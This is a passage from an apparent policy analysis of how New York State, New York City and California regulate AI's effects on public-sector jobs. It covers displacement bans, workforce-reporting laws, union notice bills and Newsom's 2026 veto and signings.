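Suppose a state benefits office has 30 agents who answer 3,000 calls a day, and a chatbot takes over 1,000 of those calls. If the chatbot uses generative AI to explain who qualifies for benefits, it probably counts as an AI system under the law, because a wrong answer could stop someone from applying. A phone menu with recorded answers would not count. Pennsylvania's chatbots, which match each question to an approved answer, would be harder to classify.

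The office can't lay off ten agents or cut everyone's hours by a third because of the chatbot. Even keeping all 30 on full pay may not be enough to comply, because answering those 1,000 calls was an existing duty. Managers could reply that the agents' duty is to answer calls, which they still do. The managers would have a much better defence if 4,500 people had been calling every day and 1,500 had given up waiting. A chatbot that answered 1,500 calls would still take a third of the total, but the agents would have the same 3,000 to answer as before.

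It is less clear whether the ban covers vacant posts. Suppose a county clerk retires and the county leaves her post empty because AI can assess the applications she handled. The county has dismissed nobody. A union could call this a "loss of position", but that phrase follows "discharge" and "displacement" and so seems to describe something that happens to an employee.

Whether the ban on transferring duties applies could depend on when the AI takes over. If it does so while the clerk is still there, or while colleagues are covering for her, it takes work that employees currently do. That may not be true if it starts after everyone has stopped doing the work. The deleted clause on future duties would have made this second case much easier for a union to win, and an employer would surely point to the deletion. The Manhattan Institute reads the act more strictly and thinks the ban rules out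 reorganising work as people leave. That reading is plausible where the remaining clerks do the same work as the one who retired. But neither reading requires the county to fill the post if her colleagues can manage without AI.

PSC-CUNY, the union for staff at the City University of New York, has negotiated a clearer rule in its contract, which requires the instructor of record for every course to hold an instructional staff title. The university therefore could not make a chatbot the instructor, though it could still cancel a course after its lecturer retires.

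A drafting assistant is the most common of the three. A caseworker who used to write her own letters and now corrects an AI's drafts, for the same hours and pay, has not suffered partial displacement. The assistant might not count as an AI system if it only tidies her wording, but a draft that recommends refusing benefits could influence the outcome.

Read literally, the ban on transferring duties would apply to that draft, because the AI now does part of her job, but it seems more natural to say that she still has the duty of writing to claimants and uses a new tool to do it. She would have a stronger complaint if her employer used the assistant as a reason to double her caseload, because the act also protects terms and conditions of employment. If the assistant only made her work duller, she would probably have no remedy.

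### The case for protecting the staff

Unions argued that the law would protect both the public and their members. The teachers' union argued that people, not software, should make decisions that could change someone's life. In the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Passes First in the Nation Legislation to Provide Oversight and Assessment*, CSEA's president, Mary Sullivan, said the 2024 bill would ensure that AI would "supplement, not replace, the public sector workforce". Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, which represents professional and technical staff, said that AI "must not come at the price of union jobs" (PEF, 2026).

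The present act protects the public from wrong decisions only indirectly. A state agency whose caseworkers decide who gets benefits can't transfer those decisions to AI, but the act doesn't require the caseworkers to check an AI's recommendation carefully. Without the clause on future duties, an agency could probably also let AI decide claims under a new programme that no employee had handled before. Unions that care about wrong decisions lost the most useful part of the law when the legislature repealed the requirement for human review.

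The argument about jobs is stronger. AI could save taxpayers money and shorten queues for claimants, but without protection a few employees could lose their income as a result. A guarantee may also make staff more willing to help improve a service. A clerk has little reason to explain awkward cases to a software developer if she expects to lose her job once the software can handle them.

### What job protection could cost

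The Empire Center, a free-market think tank in Albany, opposes the act, citing earlier technology that let the state employ far fewer clerks. The state employed about 43,400 office and clerical workers in 1988, including more than 4,600 senior stenographers. By 2023 it had 14,700 office and clerical workers, and only a small fraction of the senior stenographer jobs remain. More recently, electronic tolls replaced about 2,000 toll collectors and improved air quality, safety and travel times.

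These examples show how much a government could lose by freezing its staffing, but not that this act would have prevented the changes, because much office technology would count as basic automation. Toll collection is a better example for the critics. The act's definition includes computer vision, so it might cover cameras that read number plates. If it did, the ban could have kept toll collectors employed long after drivers stopped needing them.

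The size of the loss depends on what happens when staff leave. Suppose new software lets 88 clerks do the work of 100, at a cost of $90,000 a year for each post. The 12 surplus posts then cost $1.08 million a year. Suppose also that six clerks leave each year:

| Rule | Cost of the surplus posts |
|---|---|
| The office may lay off 12 clerks at once | None |
| No layoffs, but the office need not replace people who leave | $1.08 million in total, spread over two years |
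| The office must keep all 100 posts | $1.08 million every year |

Protecting the current clerks therefore costs about one year's saving. Keeping their posts filled after they leave costs that amount again every year. The economic objection is much stronger against a ban on transferring duties, if it also stops the office from cutting posts as clerks leave, than against a ban on layoffs. The cost is lower if the office has a backlog, because the extra clerks can process more claims.

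The Manhattan Institute goes further and argues that the act prevents "almost any productivity improvements" from AI, but the evidence it cites doesn't support that. In one study, the productivity of more than 5,000 customer-support agents rose by an average of 14% when they received an AI assistant. The agents were still doing their jobs, so the tool was closer to the caseworker's drafting assistant than to a chatbot that replaces staff. The institute also cites the British trials of Copilot, another office assistant.

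Its point about uncertainty is more persuasive. A manager who buys a useful system but misjudges an undefined term may face a labour dispute, and can avoid that risk by buying nothing. People who wait longer for a permit as a result will probably never find out why. Agencies may therefore limit AI to minor tasks even where a court would have allowed more. The Manhattan Institute adds that job protection benefits a well-organised group, while millions of residents each bear a small part of the burden and have little reason to campaign against it.

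It also warns that the idea is spreading to private employers. One New York bill would add a surcharge of 2% of business income for corporations that displace more than a set number of employees through AI.

### Evidence since July 2025

The job protections took effect for state employees on 1 July 2025, and there is little evidence so far for either side. The Manhattan Institute searched court decisions, the labour board's decisions and other public records and found no formal dispute under the act. Some disputes may be pending, because complaints and arbitration cases usually stay out of public view until they are decided, which often takes more than a year.

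The closest thing to a test was a dispute in Nassau County, on Long Island. For ten years, support staff at the district attorney's office had uploaded police records and court results, usually at night for overtime pay. Newsday reported that the office had given this work to "a robotic process" from the company SVAM, which the office paid more than $440,000 between August 2023 and June 2024. CSEA complained to the labour board on 26 September 2025 that the office should have negotiated first, and asked for the lost wages. More than 200 members and supporters rallied against the bots, according to Bowie's *CSEA to county*.

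The LOADinG Act did not cover county staff at the time, so the union relied on bargaining law. The Manhattan Institute thinks a similar complaint could now also rely on the act, but it might fail. Copying records from one system to another may count as basic automation, which the act excludes. The staff also lost overtime, whereas the act refers to cuts in *non-overtime* hours. A union could still argue that lost overtime pay is a cut in wages. Bargaining law may therefore protect these workers better than the act does.

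No cancelled project has come to light either. The Manhattan Institute predicts that agencies will avoid valuable uses of AI but does not name one that has dropped a project because of the act. The act has not stopped the state from giving its staff AI tools. In April 2026, after a pilot with more than 1,000 employees, the state extended AI training and access to its entire workforce of more than 100,000, according to NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence education and training now available* (2026). Agencies may still have dropped more ambitious plans, such as having AI process applications, without leaving a public record if managers decided against them early on.

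The unions can't yet identify a job that the act saved. Pennsylvania's officials also reported no job losses from AI, under a much weaker agreement, so if New York has no layoffs, that would not show that the ban prevented them. Comparing offices that do similar work in New York and in states without a ban would provide better evidence. If New York's offices kept more clerks after buying the same software, researchers could check whether the additional clerks helped clear more cases or only added to costs.

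The job protections expire on 1 July 2028 unless legislators renew them. In March 2026 Hochul announced a 20-member commission to recommend how the state should respond to changes AI brings to work. The commission could ask agencies for staffing, vacancy and caseload figures from before and after they adopted each AI system. The act does not require agencies to publish these figures. The state ban now covers New York City's employees, and the city has its own laws that require it to study its workforce.

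## New York City: laws that require the city to study its own workforce

The state's ban on displacement covers New York City's employees. A local law also requires the city to study how AI affects its staff, and a pending City Council bill would make agencies report on this every year. Neither measure would stop an agency from buying a tool or cutting a job, but both could be useful because hardly any governments collect the data needed to tell whether AI has changed their workforce.

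### A study, not a task force

On 18 December 2025 the Council passed a bill, Introduction 1066 (Int. 1066), by 47 votes to 1. Neither Eric Adams nor Zohran Mamdani, who replaced him as mayor on 1 January, signed it. A bill becomes law if the mayor does nothing for 30 days, so it became Local Law 25 of 2026.

PoliticsNY's *Bills outlining civil service protections against artificial intelligence and discrimination* reported that the bill would set up an interagency task force. The bill's title on the bill-tracking site intro.nyc, in *NYC Council Introduction 1066* (2024), also refers to a task force. But the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) does not create one and instead requires the city's technology department, which now operates as the Office of Technology and Innovation, to carry out a study. The Council voted on an amended version, so the task force was probably in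 the bill as Council Member Nantasha Williams introduced it in September 2024.

The change could matter to city employees because a task force usually has named members, and unions could have asked for seats. The department has to consult only the city's personnel department, the mayor's office of operations and anyone else its commissioner considers relevant. That could include unions, but the law doesn't mention them. The department also uses algorithmic tools and advises other agencies on theirs, so it will partly be judging its own work.

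### Hiring, daily work and feedback

The study must cover how these tools affect the hiring and regular work of city employees, as well as "any feedback received from employees" about using them. The feedback requirement is weak because it doesn't oblige the department to ask employees for any. DC 37, the union that criticised an AI tool at the child welfare agency, has already given the city some feedback. To find out what most employees think, the department would need an anonymous survey, since few people will tell their employer that they paste work into ChatGPT or skip the checks if their names are attached.

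The list does not include positions, vacancies, hours or pay. The department may add them, but it could comply with the law without finding out whether the city employs fewer people because of AI.

The law's only deadline is for the report, which is due within three months of the end of the study. The department could therefore take years to start or finish the study without breaking the law. The law took effect in February 2026. No report had appeared by early December, and it is unclear whether the department has begun the study. The law expires once the mayor and the Council's speaker have the report, so nobody has to repeat the study when the tools improve.

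### Which tools count

Local Law 25 takes its definition of an algorithmic tool from the earlier Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires agencies to list such tools every year. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) sets out three conditions. A tool must use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method. It must make or assist decisions about policies or how to carry them out. Those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or other interests.

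New York is one of the few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). In 2025, 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported 86 tools, up from 55 in 2024 and 31 in 2022. Agencies new to the process account for only two of the 2025 tools, but some of the increase may reflect better reporting by the others.

Like the state's ban, the definition probably leaves out a lot of office software, such as chat assistants that tidy emails and programs that copy figures from invoices. The department can choose to study more than the definition covers, and it must also study "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. That addition is useful because hiring software may not meet the definition's condition about affecting the public. The personnel department reported no algorithmic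 tools for 2025, but it may still use software to screen applicants.

Agencies certify their own entries in the annual list, and the technology office cannot independently verify all of them, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), a summary of testimony to the Council. An agency that overlooks a tool, or decides it does not count, may therefore never have to explain the omission.

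### Counting posts tool by tool

Local Law 35 requires no information about employees. In October 2024 Council Member Keith Powers introduced Int. 1099 to add it to the annual list. For each tool, agencies would have reported four numbers, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1099* (2024):

- funded posts eliminated because of the tool
- funded posts in which there was any displacement
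- salaries changed because the tool had changed someone's responsibilities
- employees who had to take new training because of the tool

The bill lapsed when the Council's session ended at the end of 2025. Carmen De La Rosa introduced a bill with the same title, Int. 161, on 29 January 2026, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 161* (2026). It would require agencies to report how algorithmic tools affect employees and particular posts. It had not become law by mid-October, and there is no sign that the Council has voted on it since. The Council can still pass it before the current session ends at the end of 2029. De La Rosa chairs the Committee on Technology, which is considering the bill.

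### The technology office's objection

Alex Foard of the Office of Technology and Innovation opposed Int. 1099 as drafted within days of its introduction. He told the Council that one AI tool was unlikely to directly affect the number of employees, their official duties or their salaries, so the bill would not produce "useful insights", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 1099*. He agreed that the city should examine how AI affects its workforce, but said the city saw AI as supporting its staff, not replacing them.

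He was largely right about the four numbers. Suppose an office has ten clerks who each work 450 minutes a day, and it introduces four tools that each save every clerk 15 minutes. Each tool frees 150 minutes a day, a third of one clerk's time. Together they free 600 minutes, so nine clerks can do the work of ten, even if the office dropped one of the tools. If a clerk then retires and the city abolishes her post, no single tool was responsible, so the agency could truthfully enter zero for each tool.

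Agencies would have other reasons to enter zero. They would be judging the cause themselves, and they could usually attribute a lost post to a budget cut or a retirement. The state's ban adds another reason, because reporting a post "eliminated due to" an AI tool might give the union evidence for a complaint.

The numbers would also not reflect changes that leave every post in place. Since July 2024 the Administration for Children's Services, the city's child welfare agency, has used a model that forecasts how many investigations each borough will have open over the next 12 months. Managers use the forecast, current team sizes and the rate at which staff leave to decide how many newly trained social workers to send to each borough. The forecast can affect where staff work and how many families each of them handles. An Int. 1099 report on the model would probably have shown no eliminated posts,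 displacement or salary changes.

### A report on one job title

These are good reasons to rewrite the bill, but not to give up on reporting. The bill's main flaw is that agencies would have to start with a tool and work out what it did to jobs. They could instead start with a job and report how it changed as they adopted AI tools, without having to say which tool caused which change.

Take the city's child protective social workers. Suppose the agency gives an AI note-taking tool to half of its field offices and makes the other half wait a year. Each half has 210 funded posts and about 2,000 open cases throughout. A useful report might look like this, with invented figures:

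| | With the tool: before | With the tool: a year later | Without it: before | Without it: a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled posts | 200 | 188 | 200 | 194 |
| Vacant posts | 10 | 22 | 10 | 16 |
| Open cases per social worker | 10 | 10.6 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Weekly hours, including unpaid ones | 44 | 42 | 44 | 44 |
| – writing notes and assessments | 16 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| – checking AI drafts | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
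| – with families | 11 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| – everything else | 17 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Records with a serious error | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% |

The offices with the tool lost 12 social workers and did not replace them. The other offices lost six, so about half of the 12 vacancies would probably have arisen anyway. The tool might have contributed to the remaining six, for instance by making managers feel less need to hire. Int. 1099's first number would still be zero, since the city kept funding all 210 posts.

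The rows on hours show that paperwork fell by six hours a week, even counting the time spent checking the software's output. Social workers spent two of those hours with families and two on other work, and their week became two hours shorter. If caseloads had risen to 13 while hours stayed at 44, the same tool would have made the job harder. The report should also describe which duties moved to the software and who now checks its output, because a table of hours cannot show that a social worker has stopped deciding what belongs in an assessment.

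The agency should choose at random which offices get the tool first, as Ireland's central bank did with its staff. Even then, a few offices can lose several people in one year by chance.

### What the figures would cost

Most of this information should be fairly easy to collect. The city knows whom it pays and which posts are empty, and the child welfare agency already uses caseloads, team sizes and departures in its forecasts. Another bill would make some of the rest public. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 646* (2026) describes a proposed public web page, run by the personnel department, with each agency's headcount, hiring, departures and salaries. The department would update the hiring and departure figures every two weeks. To be useful for the workforce studies, the page would also need figures by job title. The bill was introduced in February 2026 and went to committee.

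Hours are harder to collect because payroll records omit unpaid work. A diary kept by a random sample of staff for one week, twice a year, would probably be enough.

Measuring error rates would take the most staff time. To tell an 8% error rate from a 6% one with reasonable confidence, reviewers would have to check about 2,500 records from each group of offices. At half an hour per record, checking both groups would take 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's time. Detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% would take only about 350 records from each group. The child welfare agency's quality unit already reviews about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, but it uses a model to pick cases in which a child seems most likely to suffer severe harm. Those cases aren't typical, so the agency would also need a random sample.

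The city could not reasonably do all this for every job title. In a title held by three people, figures on hours and errors would identify individuals, and staff might fear that managers would use the figures to discipline them. Starting with a few large groups whose work AI can already do in part, such as benefits caseworkers, call-centre agents and accounts clerks, would make more sense. Accounts clerks would be included only if the Council widened the definition of a tool.

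The data for the "before" columns is urgent because some of it can't be collected later. An agency can count last year's vacancies from its records, but it can't ask last year's staff how long they were spending on notes, or check the quality of work it never sampled. If an agency introduces a tool without this baseline, the tool's effect will be harder to measure, whatever law the Council passes later.

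### The October 2026 hearing

On 5 October 2026 the whole Council held a hearing on the risks of AI, which covered much more than the city's own workforce. It lasted about ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that technology companies, former employees of AI companies, union leaders and worker advocates took part.

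De La Rosa discussed the hearing and her bill nine days later in The Chief's *Bill would study effects of AI on public-sector workers* (2026). She said company representatives had said little about how many jobs their technology might eliminate as it develops. She could not tell whether they had no analysis or were unwilling to share it, and she wanted the Council to keep investigating. She also thought more should be invested in training workers.

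Her complaint was about jobs in general, but it strengthens the case for Int. 161. If the companies can't or won't estimate job losses, the city has to collect its own evidence. Even a company that was open about job losses could not tell the city how city managers will use the time a chatbot saves.

### What a reporting duty can change

A reporting requirement is easier to pass than a ban, as the near-unanimous vote for Int. 1066 suggests, and it is less likely to block a useful tool. But it does not directly protect workers. If a report showed that caseloads had risen by a third since the agency adopted a tool, the agency would not have to lower them. Someone else, such as a union in contract talks or Council members in budget negotiations, would have to use the figures to seek a change.

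The annual list is timed better for the budget than for the unions. The technology office has to publish it by the end of March, and the Council adopts the budget by the end of June, so members could ask about a job title before they vote on its funding. The list comes late for unions because a tool that an agency started using in January 2026 need not appear until March 2027. By then, almost 15 months later, staff have changed their habits and the agency may already be renewing the contract.

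Council members would also need to know what each tool costs. Agencies do not have to disclose costs in the annual list, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024). Without them, council members could not tell, even from a good report on staff, whether the city should have spent the money on a tool or on more social workers.

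## California: the notice bill that was vetoed and the worker laws that were signed

New York City's annual list can reach a union almost 15 months after an agency starts using a tool. California's legislature tried to require notice to unions before the purchase. Assembly Bill 2656 (AB 2656) would have made public employers give a union 45 days' written notice before bringing generative AI into its members' work. Both houses passed it almost unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The same day, he signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work that unions had sought for workers in general.

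### How the bill changed between April and August

Assembly Member Cottie Petrie-Norris introduced the bill in February 2026. The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), an association of police unions, proposed it and campaigned for it. In April, PORAC was its only registered supporter, and four associations of counties and special districts opposed it.

The bill's main rule, in the version that the Assembly Committee on Public Employment and Retirement analysed in April, required an employer to give notice before acting to "develop, purchase, implement, or utilize" generative AI for a service within the "scope of work" of a job the union represents. The committee approved the bill by 7 votes to 0, and the Senate amended it on 1 July. The final version replaced "implement, or utilize" with "require the use of".

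That small change would have let public employers start using many tools without notice. Suppose a city's video-call software gains an AI note-taker in a routine update, and managers tell staff they may try it. Under the April text, the city would probably have had to tell the union first, because it was using the tool. Under the final text it would not, because it had bought nothing new and had not required staff to use the tool. Seattle's Copilot Chat, which came with licences the city already had, is a real example. A city that bought new Copilot licences would still have had to give notice, even if staff were free to ignore them. It is less clear whether renewing a licence would have counted as a purchase.

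The Senate passed the final version by 39 votes to 0 on 24 August, and the Assembly agreed to it the next day by 74 to 2. Both majorities were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature rarely overrides one.

The bill covered nearly every kind of public employer: cities, counties, special districts, state agencies, courts, public schools, colleges and universities, and transit districts. But it required little detail in the notice itself. An employer could have complied with an email saying that it planned to buy an AI tool for the records office, without naming the product or saying what it would do. Guidance from the US Department of Labor in October 2024 went further, recommending that employers explain what a system is for, how workers will interact with it and whether it will monitor them or inform decisions about their jobs, according to the Assembly Committee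 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2656 (Petrie-Norris)* (2026). The committee also pointed out that the bill did not define "scope of work", and the final version did not define it either.

### The tools that worried police officers

PORAC's main concern was software that judges officers. Its fact sheet *AB 2656 (Petrie-Norris)* warns that employers already use AI to monitor, evaluate and score staff, often without telling them. It argues that people deserve to know about any system that can influence their job.

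AB 2656 would have done little about such systems, because it applied to generative AI that performs the work of a represented job. Software that predicts which officers will attract complaints usually isn't generative AI. A chatbot that drafts performance reviews is generative, but it does a sergeant's work, so the notice would have gone to the union that represents sergeants, which may not represent the officers under review.

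Another bill, AB 1898, matched PORAC's concern more closely. It would have required employers to give workers as well as unions 90 days' written notice before deploying an AI tool to help make employment decisions or to monitor the workplace. It covered private employers too, and expressly named the state, cities, counties, school districts and public universities. Both bills could have applied to the same software. If a city bought software that drafted police reports and recorded how long each officer spent on them, AB 2656 would have required 45 days' notice of the drafting, and AB 1898 90 days' notice of the monitoring.

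The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2656 (Petrie-Norris)* (2026) reported in May that AB 1898 had passed two Assembly committees in March and was before a third. Newsom did not include AB 1898's 90-day notice among the worker protections he announced on 30 September.

### What public employers already have to negotiate

The dispute over AB 2656 was about how much an existing duty to bargain covers. Under the Meyers-Milias-Brown Act, California's cities, counties and special districts must "meet and confer in good faith" with unions about wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. Similar laws cover the state, schools, courts and universities. None of these laws lists AI as a subject of bargaining, so a union that wants to negotiate over an AI tool has to show that the tool affects working conditions.

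California's Public Employment Relations Board, the counterpart of New York's, set out a test in a 1983 case about the state's transport department. The test has three parts:

1. The subject involves the employment relationship.
2. It matters so much to both managers and employees that they are likely to come into conflict over it.
3. Collective bargaining is a suitable way to settle that conflict.

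An employer does not, however, have to negotiate over what the board calls "essential managerial prerogatives". For example, a county can decide on its own whether to open a clinic, but it has to negotiate with its union over how many hours the nurses will work there. The board developed the test under the law for state employees, and the California Assembly's *AB 2656 (Petrie-Norris)* (2026) notes that the board may apply the same test under the other laws, depending on the facts.

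Choosing software often looks like a management decision, but the software may also change staff's daily work. In such cases, a California employer can usually make the decision alone but must bargain over its effects. Partnership on AI suggested this approach, called impact bargaining, to unions in Pennsylvania.

Two lawyers who advise public agencies wrote in Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* (2026) that local employers must already give notice and negotiate when a change affects job duties or workload. They thought there might be no precedent yet for applying this rule to AI.

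### A meeting note-taker and a police report

A planning department might start using software to transcribe its staff meetings. The software would have some bearing on the employment relationship because it records what employees say at work. But if the department uses the transcript only for minutes and deletes the recording after a week, serious conflict is unlikely, and the union would probably fail the second part of the test.

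The result could be different with the same software. If managers can search months of transcripts to see who criticised a project, employees have good reason to object, and the two sides could sensibly negotiate over who may read the transcripts and how long the city keeps them. If a clerk in the department spends two days a week writing minutes, the software also takes over part of her job. The city could probably still choose the software on its own, but it would have to negotiate over what happens to her.

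A tool that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings gives the union a stronger case. Officers spend a lot of time on reports, sign them and may have to defend them in court. A city and its police union could easily disagree about whether to discipline an officer for missing a detail the tool invented. They could also disagree about workload. In the American trial with 85 officers, AI did not significantly change how long reports took, so officers could have less time per case if their chief assumed a large saving and sent them to more calls. Training, time to check drafts and discipline are ordinary subjects for negotiation. The city could reasonably argue that choosing the tool, like choosing a patrol car, is up to management.

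These are the most likely answers for some variations on the two tools. For the last two columns, they assume that writing minutes and reports falls within the scope of work of a job the union represents:

| What happens | Must the city negotiate under existing law? | Notice under the April text? | Notice under the August text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free update adds a note-taker that staff may use | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
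| The city buys a note-taker, and a clerk loses her work on minutes | Yes, at least over the effects on her | Yes | Yes |
| The city buys a report-drafting tool that officers may use | Perhaps, over discipline and training | Yes | Yes |
| The city requires officers to use the tool and sends them to more calls | Yes, at least over workload and discipline | Yes | Yes |
| An officer pastes his notes into a personal ChatGPT account | No, because the city has decided nothing | No | No |

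The bill would have mattered most in the third row, where the city might honestly believe it had nothing to negotiate and the union might disagree. In the second and fourth rows, the union already has a right to negotiate, but the bill would have required notice early enough for the union to use that right before the purchase. The bill would not have helped in the situation in the last row, although the survey of ten countries suggests that many public employees start using AI that way.

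### Do existing duties suffice?

The associations of counties and special districts called the bill too broad and unnecessary. Agencies were testing ChatGPT, Copilot, and the note-takers in Zoom and Teams, tools that the associations described as fairly harmless and often included in ordinary office software. The associations argued that existing law already required agencies to notify the union and negotiate if a tool had a significant adverse effect on employees.

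AB 2656 was based on AB 339, which took effect in January 2026 and requires local agencies to give unions 45 days' notice before seeking contractors for work within the scope of a union-represented job. The associations complained about that law too, saying it had required a great deal of time, legal work and training. The two lawyers in Bloomberg Government said AI would be harder to deal with, because it is fairly clear when a contractor would do an employee's work but much less clear when software that helps the employee does so. If a social worker dictates a case note and AI tidies the grammar, it is hard to say whether the software is performing a social worker's service, performing a typist's, or is only a writing tool.

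The notices would have been cheap. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations expected them to cost more than $150,000 in total for nearly 4,000 local agencies, and more than $150,000 for the state as an employer. The local figure works out to about $38 per agency, but the committee gave it as a minimum and said the true cost was unknown and could be significant. If each local agency sent ten notices a year and spent an hour on each at $60 an hour, the total would be $2.4 million a year. Agencies would spend most of that time deciding which tools and jobs counted, which is why the missing definition mattered.

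The notice requirement could delay useful tools as well as add paperwork. Los Angeles County uses AI to find errors in permit applications from people rebuilding after the 2025 fires, and the lawyers say it has cut processing time by half. Holding up such a tool for 45 days would leave families waiting longer. But large government purchases usually take months, and an agency could send the notice while it was still comparing vendors or drafting the contract. The delay would be a bigger problem for a department that wanted to buy 20 licences within a week.

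PORAC replied that the bill required only an email, not negotiation. That describes the text accurately but understates what unions stood to gain, because the right to negotiate over a tool is of little use to a union that doesn't know the tool exists. Under existing law, the employer first decides whether a tool affects working conditions enough to require notice, and if it decides the tool doesn't, it will say nothing. In Nassau County, New York, the union complained about the district attorney's bots two years after the office had begun paying for them.

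Forty-five days' notice would have given a union time to prepare a useful response. If a city planned to buy a tool on 1 March, it would have had to write to the union by 15 January. The union could then have asked which tasks the software would do, found out from its members where it was likely to fail, and proposed terms on checking time or discipline. The city could still have bought the tool on 1 March, unless existing law required it to finish negotiating first. The agencies were probably right to expect more requests to negotiate, and some would have concerned harmless tools.

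The unions have the stronger argument about tools that change a particular job, and the agencies have the stronger one about general office software, so a future bill could treat the two differently. It could require employers to list their general tools in one annual notice, and to give 45 days' notice of any tool that they buy for a particular occupation or require staff to use. It could also specify what the notice must contain. Unions would lose some warning about chat assistants, but agencies would not have to work out whether an email assistant does the work of every job at the agency.

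How much a notice helps workers also depends on their bargaining rights. A California union can respond to a notice by demanding to negotiate, and can take the employer to the state board if the employer refuses. In North Carolina, where state law bans bargaining with public employees, the same notice would give workers time to object or look for another job, but no way to make their employer discuss the change.

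### Two vetoes a year apart

Newsom had already vetoed a bill with a notice requirement in October 2025. Senate Bill 7 (SB 7), known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). It would also have required employers to tell workers about any automated decision-making system likely to affect them directly, and barred employers from using such systems to infer personal details such as religion.

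Newsom gave three main reasons for the veto, which the Assembly Committee on Public Employment and Retirement quotes. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even the most innocuous tools. He thought some restrictions were too broad, such as a limit on using customer ratings, which could stop companies from rewarding good employees. He also wanted to see first how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked. The rules were meant to help workers understand how automated systems use their personal data.

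The first objection would apply almost as well to AB 2656, and it closely resembles what the counties said about Zoom and Copilot. The second doesn't apply, because AB 2656 did not restrict any use of AI. The third has little force for public employees, since California's privacy law regulates businesses, not government agencies. Newsom had also accepted the principle of notice when he signed AB 339, which was announced in the same month as the SB 7 veto (Governor of California, 2025). He seems to have disliked SB 7 for requiring notice of harmless software rather than for requiring notice at all.

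The politics of the two years also differed. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom is expected to run for president and that labour leaders had said their support would depend partly on nine AI bills. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. AB 2656 was evidently not among the nine, so he could veto it without disappointing the labour leaders who were tracking those bills.

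### The four laws he signed

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, singled out four of the new laws: SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331 and AB 1883. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the protections for workers.

SB 947 bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. This was also the central rule of SB 7, and Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both bills. Suppose a county uses software to score its call-centre agents for empathy, and one agent gets low marks because her voice is hoarse. A Kaiser Permanente worker has made this complaint. Under SB 947, the county could not dismiss the agent on the score alone. A manager would have to be involved and could notice the mistake by listening to her calls, but could also approve the dismissal after only glancing at the score.

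The rule would add less protection for permanent civil servants than for most private employees, because public employers in California already need a stated cause to dismiss permanent staff and must let them respond first. Public staff on probation or temporary contracts usually lack these protections, so they would gain more.

Legislators rewrote SB 951, which deals with job losses, several times. The March version, described in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026), would have required 90 days' notice before technology displaced a certain number of workers, and barred employers from dismissing those workers during the 90 days. By May, the notice period was 60 days and applied when an employer displaced 25 or more workers within 30 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). The signed law requires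 employers to disclose when an AI system caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination, according to the governor's summary. Workers and the state would learn why jobs had gone, but would not necessarily have more time to prepare.

*SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that legislators wanted the information because they had no reliable data on how AI contributes to layoffs, hiring freezes and the loss of whole occupations. New York City's council lacks the same data on the city's own workforce. But a rule based on mass layoffs would miss jobs lost through attrition, and a threshold of 25 workers would exclude cuts as small as the six jobs Jacksonville proposed to eliminate.

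The May draft had a more useful provision for governments. It required employers to tell the state's employment department when they stopped hiring because of AI or other automation, but only if the technology was the sole cause. A city that froze hiring because of both software and falling tax revenue would not have had to report it. Newsom's office did not mention hiring in its summary of the law he signed.

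AB 1331 and AB 1883 both limit workplace surveillance. The governor's office highlighted only a ban on surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. That ban would not help the officers in PORAC's fact sheet, who worry about software that scores them while they are on patrol.

### Which of the laws bind cities and the state

California courts have often read general labour laws as excluding public employers unless the legislature made clear that it meant to include them, so it mattered that AB 1898 named the state, cities and counties in its definition of an employer. Newsom's office summarises the laws on dismissal, layoffs and surveillance as applying to "employers", which may not include the government.

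| Law | Main requirement | Does it probably bind a city or state agency? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | No discipline or dismissal based only on AI | Yes |
| SB 951 | Disclosure when AI causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Doubtful |
| AB 1883 | Limits on workplace surveillance tools | Yes |
| AB 1331 | Limits on workplace surveillance | Uncertain |

The "yes" answers for SB 947 and AB 1883 rest on a May article in Bloomberg Government, in which lawyers listed both among the bills that would restrict how public agencies use AI. The lawyers had a professional reason to get this right, but the legislature could still amend the drafts they described. SB 951 is doubtful because the events it covers, mass layoff, relocation and termination, are the same three that trigger notice under California's existing plant-closure law. That law covers industrial and commercial sites, which would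 leave out a city hall, and the new disclosure may have the same limits. For AB 1331, the answer depends on how the act defines an employer, which a union should check before relying on any of the four.

A less prominent law certainly applies to public employers, because it requires California's public colleges and universities to create training on AI, including how to buy it, for staff and students. Another bars lawyers from delegating core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. It presumably applies to city attorneys as well as private lawyers, and it protects their jobs indirectly because a licensed lawyer still has to do the work.

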